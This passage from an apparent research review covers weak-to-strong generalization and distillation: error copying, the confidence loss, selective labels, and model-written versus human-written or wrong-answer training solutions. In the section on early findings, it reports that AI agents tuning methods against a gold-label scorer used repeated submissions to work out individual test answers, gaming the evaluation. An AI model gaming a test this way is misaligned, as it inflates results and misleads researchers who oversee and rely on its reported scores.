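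Different remedies helped on different tasks. In chess, the team trained a slightly larger model on the supervisor's labels, used that model to label data for a larger one, and so on up to the largest student. This raised PGR in chess but gave only small gains on language tasks and none on reward modelling. For reward modelling, first training the student on the text of the conversations, without the preferences, added roughly 10 to 20 points of PGR.

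### Copying the supervisor's mistakes

A student that reproduced its supervisor's answers perfectly would have a PGR of zero. The students in these experiments copied some of their supervisors' mistakes. A student that answered every question correctly would agree with a 60%-accurate supervisor on 60% of questions, so a student that agrees on 75% must share the supervisor's mistakes on at least 15% of questions. Burns and colleagues found that agreement was often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy.

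When the student was much larger than the supervisor, its accuracy often rose and then fell within the first pass through the training data. No example had been repeated, so the student was probably learning the supervisor's systematic errors rather than memorising individual labels. Stopping when accuracy on gold labels peaked would have added about 15 points of PGR on language tasks and 5 on reward modelling, but a developer without gold labels could not identify that peak.

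Extra labels can have a similar effect. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) analyses simple regression models in which an intermediate number of weak labels works best. It also cites experiments on distilling language models in which adding teacher-labelled examples eventually removed the student's advantage. Too many labels make the student worse in these cases, whereas in the previous section's toy calculation, more labels from a teacher with systematic errors only stopped helping.

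Burns and colleagues found that larger students agreed less often with the supervisor when it was wrong, even though their greater capacity could have let them learn more of its habits. They suggest that the errors of smaller models are hard for pretrained models to fit, at least with limited data. Human errors may be easier to fit, because a model trained on large amounts of human writing is likely to be good at predicting what a person would say, including when the person is wrong. These experiments may therefore understate how much a model would imitate human supervisors.

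### The confidence loss

To reduce imitation, Burns and colleagues added a term to the loss that rewards the student for confidence in its own answers. The effect is to mix the weak label with the student's current answer, rounded to 0 or 1:

`target = (1 − α) × weak label + α × rounded student answer`

Suppose α is 0.5, the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 0.3 and the student gives it 0.8. Ordinary training pulls the student towards 0.3. With the confidence loss, the student's answer rounds to 1 and the target becomes 0.65. The gradient on the student's score shrinks from 0.5 to 0.15, so the student can keep favouring "yes".

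The same mechanism preserves the student's mistakes. For example, the right answer might be "yes", with the supervisor giving it a probability of 0.9 and the student giving it 0.4. The student's answer then rounds to 0 and the target is 0.45, so the supervisor's correction is almost lost. The method therefore depends on the student usually being right when the two disagree.

The confidence loss raised median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80% for the smallest supervisor and the largest student. Students also copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes. With smaller students, the loss did slightly worse than ordinary training, and on some datasets it lowered accuracy.

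### When a student can beat its supervisor

A student can only beat its supervisor by disagreeing with it. For one to score 75% and the other 60%, they must give different answers to at least 15% of the questions. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove a version of this for probabilities, measuring both errors and disagreement by KL divergence:

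`|student error − supervisor error| ≤ C × √disagreement`

Here C is a constant. Training on weak labels reduces the disagreement and therefore the student's maximum possible gain. The same bound means that a student that stays close to its supervisor can't become much worse than the supervisor. The bound does not determine which of the two will be more accurate.

That depends on which errors the student is able to learn. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, work this out for students that fit a linear model to a fixed set of features. Such a student inherits the part of the supervisor's error that its features can represent and filters out the rest. It also has some error of its own, which would remain even with perfect labels. For squared error:

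`student error = error with perfect labels + inherited supervisor error`

The student therefore beats its supervisor when the error it filters out is larger than the error it would have with perfect labels. In one of Li and Cai's examples, the supervisors' average squared error is 5 in two situations, but the student's is 3 in one and 6 in the other. These numbers would result, for example, if the supervisor's error consisted of parts of 4 and 1, and the student had an error of 2 with perfect labels. If the student filters out the 4, its total error is 2 + 1 = 3. If it filters out the 1, the total is 2 + 4 = 6.

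A developer can't always tell from unlabelled data which of these situations they are in. Li and Cai construct two cases that look identical without gold labels. In one, the student's squared error is 3 lower than its supervisor's, and in the other it is 1 higher. Gold labels can distinguish the cases, and the number needed to choose among a few supervisors does not grow with the size of the student's feature set. These results apply to linear students, and fine-tuning a whole language model is not linear, so they are more useful for explaining the mechanism than for predicting the outcome of a particular run.

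Some evidence from language models suggests that the supervisor's and student's errors need to differ. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, trained 12 supervisor-student pairs on 15 tasks. Students gained more where their mistakes overlapped less with the supervisor's. The correlation between similarity and gain was −0.85, but only −0.35 after controlling for the accuracy gap between the two models, so similarity explains much less than the first figure suggests.

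Goel and colleagues also found that students learned things from their supervisors that models trained on gold labels had not learned. On questions that the supervisor answered correctly and the gold-trained model got wrong, the student was right 42% of the time. Such gains may become harder to obtain, because across 130 language models, the more capable ones made mistakes that were more alike.

### Using only some of the weak labels

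If a strong student model already knows an answer, a weak label can only confirm it or mislead the student. In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Huang and Li (2026) therefore train the student to predict whether it can answer a question correctly. When the predicted probability is above 0.8, the student trains on its own answer. Otherwise it trains on the weak label, adjusted slightly towards the labels of similar questions.

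The table gives accuracy when GPT-2 supervised a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on science questions (SciQ), yes/no questions about a passage (BoolQ) and common-sense reading (CosmosQA).

| Dataset | Supervisor | Student, all weak labels | Student, confidence loss | Student, selective labels | Student, gold labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ | 64.7 | 77.9 | 82.2 | 83.3 | 93.4 |
| BoolQ | 64.9 | 65.9 | 62.2 | 68.6 | 89.9 |
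| CosmosQA | 67.2 | 72.0 | 73.4 | 75.1 | 89.7 |

Selective training gave the best weakly supervised student on all three datasets, but training on gold labels still scored 10 to 21 points higher. Replacing the GPT-2 supervisor with a 1.8-billion-parameter Qwen model helped more than improving the training method. Ordinary training on all the Qwen model's labels reached 88.1, 80.9 and 81.4, higher than any method achieved with GPT-2. Selective training with the Qwen supervisor came within 3 to 7 points of training on gold labels.

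The method still needs ground truth, because the student learns to judge its own knowledge from other datasets with gold answers. *Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026) also uses gold answers, but to learn to judge the teacher. A small network uses the teacher's internal activations at the end of an answer to estimate whether the answer is right. The network is trained on one labelled benchmark and then scores the teacher's answers on others, and the student trains only on the highest-scoring answers.

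On general-knowledge questions, students trained on the filtered labels were statistically indistinguishable from gold-trained ones in five of eight settings, better in one and worse in two. The filter kept labels that were nearly all correct, so these results don't show that inaccurate labels are as good as gold. With a Qwen teacher that was right 53% of the time, about 98% of the labels the filter kept were right.

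In chess, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen student scored 44.1% when trained on filtered teacher labels and 39.9% when trained on the same number of gold labels. Nearly all of this advantage came from the filter choosing easier puzzles. When Uzunoğlu and colleagues kept those puzzles but substituted the gold moves, the student scored 43.6%. The chess engine Stockfish also rated a few of the teacher's supposed mistakes as stronger than the gold moves. Gold labels did better with a 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 student, which scored 54.5% with them and 41.5% with filtered labels.

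A strong model can sometimes be trained without a supervisor. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, search for a set of labels in which a pretrained model can predict each label from the others and no two labels contradict each other. They then train the model on those labels. On the task of guessing which of two blog posts a man had written, this method matched the 80% accuracy obtained with gold labels, while human annotators reached 60%.

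The method failed on a preference the team had invented, for poems that mention the sun. The model had no basis for connecting that preference with a poem's quality, and it did no better than guessing. Consistent labels can bring out a concept the model already has, but they can't reveal what a particular person wants.

### Which early findings have held up

The basic result has replicated well. EleutherAI, an open-model research group, used a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to supervise an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The student beat its supervisor on all 21 datasets where there was a gap to close.

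The confidence loss has been less reliable. EleutherAI found that it beat ordinary training on 16 of the 21 datasets, but the average improvement was not statistically significant. *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice* (2025) reports a slight improvement with GPT-2 models. Both results are consistent with those of Burns and colleagues, who saw their largest gains with far bigger students, and EleutherAI notes that the original results suggest little effect at the sizes it tested. The BoolQ result above is stronger evidence that the loss can fail, because it left a much larger student less accurate than its supervisor.

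Predicting human preferences has also remained difficult. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues report a best PGR of 0.23 after spending seven days tuning four earlier methods on a chat-preference task. They then gave the problem to nine AI agents running Claude Opus 4.6, which reached 0.97 in five days.

That is a very large improvement, but the agents could submit predictions for scoring against gold labels as often as they liked, and some used the scores to work out individual test answers. The search therefore relied on ground truth that a real supervisor of a stronger model would not have. The team tried two of the methods on new tasks. One worked on both mathematics and code, and the other only on mathematics. When the team tried one of the agents' better methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with production training infrastructure, the score rose by half a point, which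 was within the noise.

Methods that use no supervisor, or only labels for easier problems, have similar trouble outside the settings where they first worked. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava et al., 2026) tested them on datasets built to reproduce three realistic difficulties, and no method reliably did well.

### Better than no training, but not equal to ground truth

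PGR compares the student with its supervisor, so it can be high even if the student learned almost nothing from the weak labels. In one of the general-knowledge experiments by Uzunoğlu and colleagues, the teacher scored 43.1%, and the student scored 73.8% before any fine-tuning. Training on unfiltered weak labels raised the student's score to 74.7%, while training on gold labels instead raised it to 81.2%. The student's PGR after weak training is 0.83, but it would have been 0.81 with no training. Measured from the student's own starting point, the weak labels recovered only 12% of the available improvement.

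In experiments by Goel and colleagues, fine-tuning on weak labels raised the students' average score from 75.1% to 82.5%, while fine-tuning on gold labels raised it to 86.3%.

Training on weak labels can also be worse than not training at all. *A transfer learning framework for weak-to-strong generalization* (2024) describes teaching GPT-4o-mini a style using a weaker model's written answers. The student became less accurate, and passing the answers through an intermediate model only partly prevented this. Mixing in the student's own answers improved accuracy, but the student then learned less of the style.

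Burns and colleagues usually made their weak supervisors by fine-tuning small models on ground truth. Outside an experiment, a developer with plenty of gold labels could train the strong model directly on them, and the ceiling scores suggest that this would usually work better than using a weak teacher.

The results may overstate how well this approach would work on tasks that people can't judge. The strong models had probably seen similar questions and good human answers during pretraining, which would make the right behaviour easier to bring out. People can't have written such examples for abilities that no human has. Burns and colleagues partly tested this concern with image models that had never seen a class label in pretraining. Supervised by AlexNet, a much weaker image classifier from 2012, the students still became considerably more accurate than their supervisor.

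## Model-written versus human-written solutions

Worked solutions vary in style far more than yes/no labels do. Two solutions can reach the same answer by the same method but differ in length, layout and wording, and a student may learn much more from one than from the other.

The best early evidence for this comes from Ren, Wu and Liu (2024), in *I Learn Better If You Speak My Language*. They fine-tuned two small chat models, Mistral-7B and Llama-2-13B, on up to 1,000 questions from one dataset at a time. For the same questions, they compared solutions written by the humans who built the dataset, by GPT-4 and by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The table gives the percentage of test questions each student model got right.

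| Task | Student | Before training | Human solutions | GPT-4 solutions | Claude solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | Mistral | 41.3 | 43.4 | 59.7 | 58.6 |
| | Llama | 35.0 | 36.4 | 42.8 | 43.3 |
| MATH algebra | Mistral | 18.5 | 20.6 | 30.2 | 27.7 |
| | Llama | 12.5 | 12.6 | 15.0 | 13.7 |
| ECQA (common sense) | Mistral | 50.4 | 68.0 | 72.2 | 71.4 |
| | Llama | 59.7 | 63.1 | 65.6 | 67.8 |
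| MBPP (coding) | Mistral | – | 27.6 | 35.4 | 37.0 |
| | Llama | – | 20.0 | 20.2 | 20.4 |
| HumanEval (coding) | Mistral | – | 32.3 | 36.6 | 37.2 |
| | Llama | – | 14.6 | 15.9 | 14.0 |

Training on human solutions raised Mistral's GSM8K score by about two points, while training on GPT-4's solutions to the same questions raised it by 18. Llama gained much less from switching to model-written solutions, and almost nothing on coding. With Claude's HumanEval solutions, Llama solved only one fewer problem out of 164 than with the human ones.

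Training on human solutions could also damage skills that the training did not target. Mistral's GSM8K score fell from 41.3% to 26.4% after training on human algebra solutions, but rose to 55.3% after training on GPT-4's. Llama's results again differed, with scores of 36.0% after training on human algebra solutions, 35.0% after GPT-4's and 31.7% after Claude's.

A follow-up, *Efficient Response Generation Strategy Selection for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models*, repeated the comparison with newer students and GPT-4o as a teacher. On GSM8K, Mistral scored about 44% with human solutions and 62% with GPT-4o's, and Llama 3 scored about 68% and 82%. Qwen2.5-7B scored about 90% with either. Qwen also scored nearly the same with either on the other tasks that had human-written reasoning, including geometry, where its accuracy of about 67% left plenty of room to improve. In general, the choice of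 solutions mattered little wherever a student learned hardly more from 1,000 examples than from 100.

Some datasets contain only bare answers, with no human reasoning. The follow-up found that training on these answers sometimes gave the best score on the task itself. On WinoGrande, which asks what a pronoun-like blank refers to, Llama 3 scored 76.6% after training on bare answers and 69.5% after training on GPT-4o's explanations. But training on bare answers could hurt performance on other tasks. Llama 3 scored only 14% on GSM8K after training on bare answers to DROP, a reading task that involves arithmetic, compared with 78% after training on explanations for the same questions. Training on bare answers had taught the model to skip the working that GSM8K requires.

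### Familiarity or detail

Ren and colleagues attributed the advantage of model-written solutions to familiarity, which they measured as the student's perplexity on the solutions before training. For Mistral, human-written GSM8K solutions had a perplexity of 4.5 and GPT-4's had 2.35. On ECQA, the figures were 51.3 and 6.35. They proposed that text from one language model is familiar to any other, perhaps because the models share so much pretraining data, and that models learn better from familiar text.

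Another possible explanation for the gain is that GPT-4's solutions are more detailed. Its algebra solutions averaged 329 tokens, about twice the length of the human ones. To test this, the researchers had GPT-4 write even more detailed step-by-step solutions, averaging 452 tokens. Training Mistral on them lowered its algebra score from 30.2% to 23.9%. Training it on human solutions that GPT-4 had expanded to 484 tokens, keeping the original wording as far as possible, gave a score of 22.3%. Extra detail is therefore not enough to explain the gain, but it may contribute, since the human solutions could be too terse for a small model and the longest solutions needlessly complicated.

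The paraphrase test comes closer to isolating the effect of familiarity. GPT-4 paraphrased each of its own solutions, and the researchers measured the perplexity of both versions under the student. They put the lower-perplexity (more familiar) version of each solution in one training set and the other version in a second set, so the two sets should contain the same reasoning in different words.

On GSM8K, Mistral scored 60.0% when trained on the familiar set, which had a perplexity of 2.2, and 54.7% when trained on the unfamiliar set, which had a perplexity of 5.6. On algebra, it scored 30.3% with the familiar set and 23.1% with the unfamiliar one. The familiar set led to higher scores in all 12 comparisons across two teachers, two students and three tasks, although Llama's margin was only 0.1 points with GPT-4's solutions to ECQA.

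This is good evidence that wording matters, but the familiar sets for Claude seem to have been its original solutions, since they had the same perplexities and produced the same scores. If so, the test compared originals with paraphrases, which can introduce mistakes or awkward phrasing as well as unfamiliar words.

The results also suggest that familiarity explains only part of the gap between human and model solutions. The unfamiliar GPT-4 paraphrases had a higher perplexity for Mistral than the human GSM8K solutions did (5.6 against 4.5) but still beat them by 11 points, so perplexity is not all that matters. Rewording GPT-4's solutions removed only about five points of their 16-point lead over the human ones. On algebra, it removed about seven points of a ten-point lead, so familiarity could account for most of that gap.

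Perplexity also poorly predicts which model-written version will work best. The next table compares several kinds of GSM8K solution that Claude wrote for Mistral.

| Solutions | Perplexity | Average tokens | Mistral's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 4.54 | 129 | 43.4 |
| Claude, from the question alone | 2.36 | 156 | 58.6 |
| Claude, human solution in its own words | 2.90 | 160 | 61.4 |
| Claude, step by step | 2.04 | 229 | 58.7 |
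| Claude, human wording kept, split into steps | 2.31 | 208 | 49.0 |
| Claude, human wording kept, with added detail | 2.01 | 256 | 52.3 |

The least familiar of Claude's versions gave the best score, while the most familiar text gave one of the lower scores. The two versions that kept the human wording did worst of the five. One possible reason is that the human GSM8K solutions contain calculator notes such as "48/2 = <<48/2=24>>24", which add nothing to the reasoning and that a student would rarely write unprompted.

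*Efficient Response Generation Strategy Selection for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models* shows that style can easily distort perplexity. When GPT-4o deliberately repeated itself in answers to common-sense questions, those answers had lower perplexity for Mistral than GPT-4o's normal answers did, even though Mistral would almost never write that way. The repetition lowered perplexity because text is easier to predict when it has already appeared.

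The paper's remedy is to show the student one of its own answers to a different question, tell it to follow that style, and then measure the perplexity of the candidate text. Using this score on 50 examples to choose among ways of generating solutions gave an average accuracy of 64.2%. Always using the best single method would have given about 63.5%, so the better measure helps, but only slightly.

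### The teachers were usually right

None of this tests a teacher that is often wrong. According to the follow-up, the version of GPT-4 that Ren and colleagues used answered 92.1% of the GSM8K training questions and 82.5% of the algebra questions correctly. Claude answered 95.6% and 90.1% correctly. On ECQA, the researchers gave the teachers the correct option and asked them only to explain it.

The algebra result is the most informative here because about 175 of GPT-4's 1,000 solutions were wrong, yet Mistral still learned much more from them than from human solutions. Removing the wrong solutions lowered Mistral's score only slightly, from 30.1% to 29.3%. Claude was more accurate on algebra than GPT-4 but produced slightly weaker students. At these accuracies, how the teachers write seems to matter more than how often they are right.

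This finding can't be assumed to hold for a teacher that is right 55% of the time. Rewording the same solutions changed Mistral's mathematics scores by between five and nine points, which gives a rough idea of how much familiarity alone affects scores. The experiments did not measure how much a student loses when nearly half of its worked solutions are wrong, so they can't show whether familiar wording would make up for that loss.

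### Correct content in the student's own words

A developer with ground truth can get text that is both correct and familiar to the student, for example by having the student rewrite each reference solution in its own style. Ren and colleagues showed Mistral two human solutions alongside its own correct solutions to the same questions, then asked it to rewrite the remaining human solutions in its own style. They kept only the rewrites whose final answer still matched the reference.

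On GSM8K, Mistral scored 51.0% after training on its own rewrites of the human solutions, against 43.4% after training on the originals, even though it had only 73.7% as many training examples. On ECQA, 91.2% of rewrites kept the right answer, and the score rose by one point.

The method worked poorly on algebra, where only 24% of the rewrites kept the right answer, even though Mistral had been given the complete solution. Training on the 240 or so correct rewrites gave 19.6%, compared with 20.6% from all 1,000 human solutions and 25.7% from Mistral's own answer-checked solutions. The rewrites were still better than the human solutions to the same 240 questions, which gave 17.4%. A student that needs help with algebra also tends to make mistakes when restating it, and the questions whose rewrites stay correct are probably the easier ones. The researchers left Llama-2-13B out of this experiment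 because it followed the rewriting instructions so poorly.

In *Self-Distillation Bridges Distribution Gap in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Yang, Pang and colleagues (2024) had already tried a version that keeps every question. When the model's rewrite of a solution changed the final answer, they trained on the original solution instead. With Llama-2-7B-chat, GSM8K accuracy was 29.4% before training, 31.9% after training on the originals and 34.4% after training on the mixture of rewrites and originals.

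The larger benefit of training on the rewrites was that the model stayed good at answering general requests. Before training, a GPT-4 judge preferred its answers to those of an older OpenAI model 66.0% of the time. Training on the original GSM8K solutions cut this to 23.4%, while training on the rewrites left it at 66.7%. On one coding dataset, though, the model trained on the rewrites scored 0.6 points lower than the one trained on the originals.

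The other hybrid, minimal correction, starts from the student's answer instead of the reference. The student attempts each question, and if its answer is right, that answer becomes the training target. If the answer is wrong, GPT-4 corrects it while changing as few words as possible. In one example, the question is how many pages someone writes in a year if he sends a three-page letter to each of two friends twice a week. The student counts two letters a week and gets 312 pages. GPT-4 changes the count to four, recalculates the total as 624, and keeps the student's chatty opening and layout.

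Student models trained on minimally corrected answers did about as well as those trained on GPT-4's own solutions. With the corrected answers, Mistral scored 56.2% on GSM8K (against 59.7% with GPT-4's solutions), 31.4% on algebra (against 30.2%) and 40.9% on HumanEval (against 36.6%). The corrected answers were shorter than GPT-4's on average, which is further evidence that longer explanations are not the main source of the gain.

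However, training on another model's corrected answers sometimes worked as well as training on the student's own, at least between Mistral and Llama. On HumanEval, Mistral scored slightly higher with corrected Llama answers (42.7%) than with corrected answers of its own. Llama generally did better with its own, but not on MBPP.

Minimal correction depends heavily on the corrector. Ren and colleagues report that even GPT-4 often failed to fix a wrong answer, and that the corrector must be able to follow the whole solution. A teacher that is right only half the time would leave many errors in place and might introduce new ones, and the wording would make those errors easy for the student to learn.

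### When another model's text does harm

Results with newer students count against the claim that any model's text is familiar to a student. In the 2026 chat-answer experiments described in the first section, researchers trained several Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek students on different teachers' answers to Alpaca, a collection of general chat requests, and tested each student on 200 problems from each of four benchmarks. Even text from stronger models made Qwen students worse at mathematics.

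Most students kept their scores on instruction following and on multiple-choice knowledge questions, which need only a one-token answer. Some did much worse on competition mathematics, which needs long reasoning, and their scores fell more on harder problems. Removing the few mathematics questions from the chat data made no difference. The teacher's weakness explained the loss only partly, because the fitted trend predicted a substantial loss even when teacher and student were equally good.

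Several further results fit the researchers' explanation that students adopt a reasoning style they use badly:

- Starting a damaged student's solution with some text from its undamaged version improved the rest.
- Students that can reason before answering lost less when training covered only their final answers and left the reasoning alone.
- When a student trained on its own answers written in the voice of a pirate, it lost little or no mathematical ability.

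The pirate result separates style from reasoning, which perplexity combines. Pirate talk is an unusual style, but the reasoning was still the student's own. The researchers consider each piece of evidence weak by itself, and the explanation remains tentative.

Chat answers from different models differ in content as well as wording, so it is unclear whether the wording was to blame. In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, de la Fuente and Conmy (2026) kept the content as constant as they could. GPT-4.1 wrote answers designed to teach a small Qwen student a particular attitude, such as concern for animal welfare. Several models, including the student, then rewrote those answers. The table shows how students trained on each set of rewrites did on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science.

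| Who rewrote the answers | GPQA accuracy |
|---|---|
| No training | 73–74% |
| The student, Qwen3.5-4B | 67–69% |
| A larger Qwen model | 68–69% |
| GPT-4.1 or Claude Sonnet 5 | 57–60% |

The less probable the text was under the student, the more accuracy the student lost. Perplexity therefore seems more informative here than in the chat experiments, where content, teachers and students all varied. However, four rewriters are too few to separate the effect of unfamiliarity from other differences between the models. The pattern appeared only on GPQA. General-knowledge scores did not clearly differ between the groups, and all the trained students lost about the same amount of accuracy on mathematics.

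Familiar wording had a cost too. The student's own rewrites preserved more of its scientific ability, but GPT-4.1's taught the intended attitude more strongly.

These findings are compatible with the 2024 results because the experiments make different comparisons. Ren and colleagues showed that another model's text was usually better than human text, while the 2026 experiments compare another model's text with the student's own text or with no training at all. Even in the 2024 data, GPT-4's GSM8K solutions had a higher perplexity under Mistral (2.35) than Mistral's own corrected solutions (1.67). The students have also changed. Mistral-7B solved only 41% of GSM8K before training, so switching to GPT-4's way of solving problems could do little harm. Current Qwen models have been trained extensively to reason in their own way, and a different way can easily work worse for them, even when it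 comes from a better model.

Mixing some of the student's own text into the training data can prevent much of the damage. de la Fuente and Conmy trained Qwen3-32B on about 10,000 answers by Claude Opus, and its GPQA score fell from about 70% to 48%. When they added about 3,000 of Qwen's own answers to unrelated requests, the model scored 68.7% and still learned the intended behaviour. Claude Sonnet's answers to the same unrelated requests did not help, so the benefit came from Qwen having written the answers, not from the variety of the questions. Training on Qwen's answers afterwards, instead of mixing them in, also restored the GPQA score but erased most of the intended behaviour.

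Training on another model's text can make a student worse even at the task the text is supposed to teach. In *How to Fine-Tune a Reasoning Model?*, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on programming solutions by GPT-OSS-120B, a model much better at programming. The student's score on LiveCodeBench, a set of recent programming problems, fell from 55.1% to 41.3%. On OJBench, a harder set, it fell from 18.8% to 8.7%.

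They then had the two models write each solution together, with the student writing connecting phrases, such as "Okay, let's see", and the teacher writing the substantive parts, such as formulas and code. The models took turns producing up to 20 tokens, and a small classifier cut off each turn where the text became the kind the other model was supposed to write. The student also wrote the final answer. Training on these joint solutions raised the two scores to 62.9% and 25.4%. All the training runs used the same learning rate, so a high rate alone can't explain why the teacher's unedited solutions did so much harm.

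This is the clearest case in which a student benefited from a teacher's knowledge only after the developers removed the teacher's style. The procedure still relies on the teacher being good at the task. If the teacher were often wrong, the procedure would rewrite its mistakes in the student's style.

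## Training on reasoning that reaches wrong answers

The teachers in the previous section answered most of their training questions correctly. *Shape of Thought* (Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) instead trained students only on solutions with wrong final answers. On several tasks, these students did better than students trained on correct solutions written by people.

The students were the base models Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-1.5B. The main teacher, Gemma-2-27B-IT, wrote 64 solutions to each training problem, and an automatic checker sorted them by whether the final answer was correct. The researchers then randomly picked one solution with a right answer and one with a wrong answer for each problem that had them.

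For MATH, which has 7,500 competition problems with human solutions, this gave 5,809 right-answer traces and 6,076 wrong-answer ones. GSM8K yielded only 594 wrong-answer traces, so the researchers cut the other GSM8K sets to the same size. On MBPP, a wrong answer was a program that ran but failed at least one test, and each set had 354 examples. The fourth task, Countdown, asks for an equation that combines given numbers to reach a target, such as making 57 from 50, 42, 63 and 86. It has no human solutions, so the researchers compared only right-answer and wrong-answer traces, with 7,131 of each.

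The table shows each student's best test accuracy during training, in per cent. The "untrained" column shows accuracy with the better of two prompts, one with four worked examples and one with none.

| Task | Student | Untrained | Human solutions | Wrong-answer traces | Right-answer traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Gemma | 17 | 17 | 19 | 23 |
| | Llama | 19 | 19 | 23 | 22 |
| | Qwen | 53 | 56 | 53 | 52 |
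| GSM8K | Gemma | 25 | 29 | 40 | 38 |
| | Llama | 39 | 39 | 59 | 58 |
| | Qwen | 69 | 70 | 69 | 70 |
| MBPP | Gemma | – | 22 | 26 | 29 |
| | Llama | – | 40 | 43 | 49 |
| | Qwen | – | 28 | 45 | 47 |
| Countdown | Gemma | 6 | – | 16 | 36 |
| | Llama | 16 | – | 21 | 38 |
| | Qwen | 9 | – | 18 | 34 |

Training on wrong-answer traces beat training on human solutions in seven of the nine comparisons. The two exceptions were Qwen's mathematics results, where the student was already strong and no training set helped much.

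Part of the wrong-answer traces' advantage, however, comes from how little Gemma and Llama learned from the human solutions. On MATH, both models scored no higher after training on those solutions than they had before training, when prompted with four worked examples.

Using the best score from each run also makes some results look better than they are. Llama's best MATH score was four points higher with wrong-answer traces than with human solutions, but its average over the whole run was two points lower (15% against 17%). Gemma's result is more reliable. Over five repeated runs, its MATH scores averaged 16.2% with human solutions, 18.3% with wrong-answer traces and 22.3% with right-answer traces. Wrong-answer traces beat human solutions at every batch size and learning rate tried, by two or three points, or about 10 to 15 of the test's 500 problems.

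Right answers mattered most on Countdown, where Gemma scored 36% when trained on right-answer traces and 16% when trained on wrong-answer ones. Of the wrong-answer traces, the researchers kept only those whose final equation obeyed the rules, so they could still teach a student to write a legal equation. But they contained no examples of finding a combination that works, which is the main difficulty of the task.

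### Sound steps and wrong answers

A solution can fail because of one slip in otherwise good reasoning. In one MATH problem, the task is to count the ways to choose four courses from six, including English and at least one of the two mathematics courses. The correct method has three cases (both mathematics courses, only algebra, only geometry) with three options each, for a total of nine. In one wrong-answer trace, the teacher sets up these cases correctly but counts six ways to choose two subjects from three, instead of three, and gets 15. In one right-answer trace, it counts the first case three times and gets nine by luck. A student would probably learn more about counting from the wrong-answer trace.

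Chandra and colleagues inspected ten right-answer traces and ten wrong-answer traces from this teacher. Four of the right-answer traces had wrong reasoning, and six of the wrong-answer traces had only minor problems. In the same number of traces from a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, the figures were two and seven. Forty traces are too few to estimate precise rates, but they show that sorting by final answer only roughly separates good reasoning from bad.

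A reasoning trace that reaches a wrong answer can still contain mostly correct steps. Suppose a teacher writes ten-step solutions, gets each step right 95% of the time, independently, and reaches a wrong answer whenever it makes a slip. About 60% of its solutions will be correct. The other 40% will have 1.25 slips on average, so nearly nine in ten of their steps will still be correct. A wrong yes/no label, by contrast, has no correct part to learn from.

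The student also trains on the teacher's mistakes. These probably do little harm unless the teacher keeps repeating them, because they vary from trace to trace while sound steps recur across many traces.

Final answers can also be a misleading measure of the student's reasoning. *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* (2026) examined the individual steps a medical model wrote before and after distillation from a stronger teacher. The model's answers became more accurate, but the error rate in steps that proposed or compared diagnoses rose from 31.1% to 61.8%.

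### How much flawed reasoning a student can tolerate

Chandra and colleagues tested errors worse than slips by asking the teacher to write completely flawed solutions, with invented formulas at every step. In one problem, 24 lemons make 32 gallons of lemonade, and the task is to find how many lemons make four gallons. The correct answer is three. In the flawed solution, the teacher multiplies the ratio by the square root of 24, later divides by the cube root of four, and gets 9.26.

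The researchers mixed these solutions with traces that reached the right answer, in increasing proportions, and trained Gemma-2-2B on each mixture. The starting loss in the table measures how unfamiliar each set was to the student.

| Training set | MATH accuracy | Difference from human solutions | Starting loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human solutions | 17 | – | 0.86 |
| Right-answer traces | 23 | +6 | 0.57 |
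| 25% wholly flawed | 18 | +1 | 0.55 |
| 50% wholly flawed | 14 | −3 | 0.59 |
| 75% wholly flawed | 12 | −5 | 0.58 |
| 100% wholly flawed | 8 | −9 | 0.59 |
| Ordinary wrong-answer traces | 19 | +2 | 0.58 |

All the model-written sets were about equally familiar, yet accuracy fell by 15 points as the share of flawed solutions rose from zero to 100%. Bad reasoning therefore does harm even when its wording is familiar. A student trained only on flawed solutions did worse than the untrained model, which scored 12% with no worked examples.

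The advantage over human solutions disappears between 25% and 50% flawed. Linear interpolation puts the crossover at about 31%, but this does not mean that a teacher needs to be 69% accurate, because the kind of error mattered more than the number of wrong answers. The ordinary wrong-answer traces and the wholly flawed solutions both had a final-answer accuracy of zero, yet one set gave 19% and the other 8%.

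The break-even point also depends on the teacher and the student. Gemma-2-27B-IT solved more than three-quarters of the MATH problems at least once in 64 attempts, so many of its failed attempts were probably close to correct. A teacher that did not understand the problems would produce failures more like the lemonade solution. A student that learned more from human solutions would reach break-even with fewer flawed traces.

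### How much familiarity explains

Chandra and colleagues attribute the success of wrong-answer traces partly to their sound steps and partly to their familiarity to the student. To test familiarity, they had Gemma-2-27B-IT paraphrase the human solutions while keeping the same logic. Gemma-2-9B, a larger student, scored 37% on MATH after training on the paraphrases, against 34% with right-answer traces, 32% with wrong-answer traces and 30% with the original human solutions. Gemma-2-2B scored 20% with the paraphrases, three points higher than with the originals but three lower than with right-answer traces. On MBPP, training on paraphrased human programs gave scores 5 to 18 points higher than training on the originals, and one or two points higher than training on wrong-answer programs.

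These results support training on correct content in a model's wording, but they don't show that the familiarity of the wording caused the gain. Paraphrasing lowered perplexity only from 4.00 to 3.87. The one paraphrase the paper prints in full also ends with the answer phrase that the test prompt asks for, while the human solution does not, so some of the gain may come from learning the expected format. The earlier comparison of low- and high-perplexity paraphrases is better evidence that wording matters.

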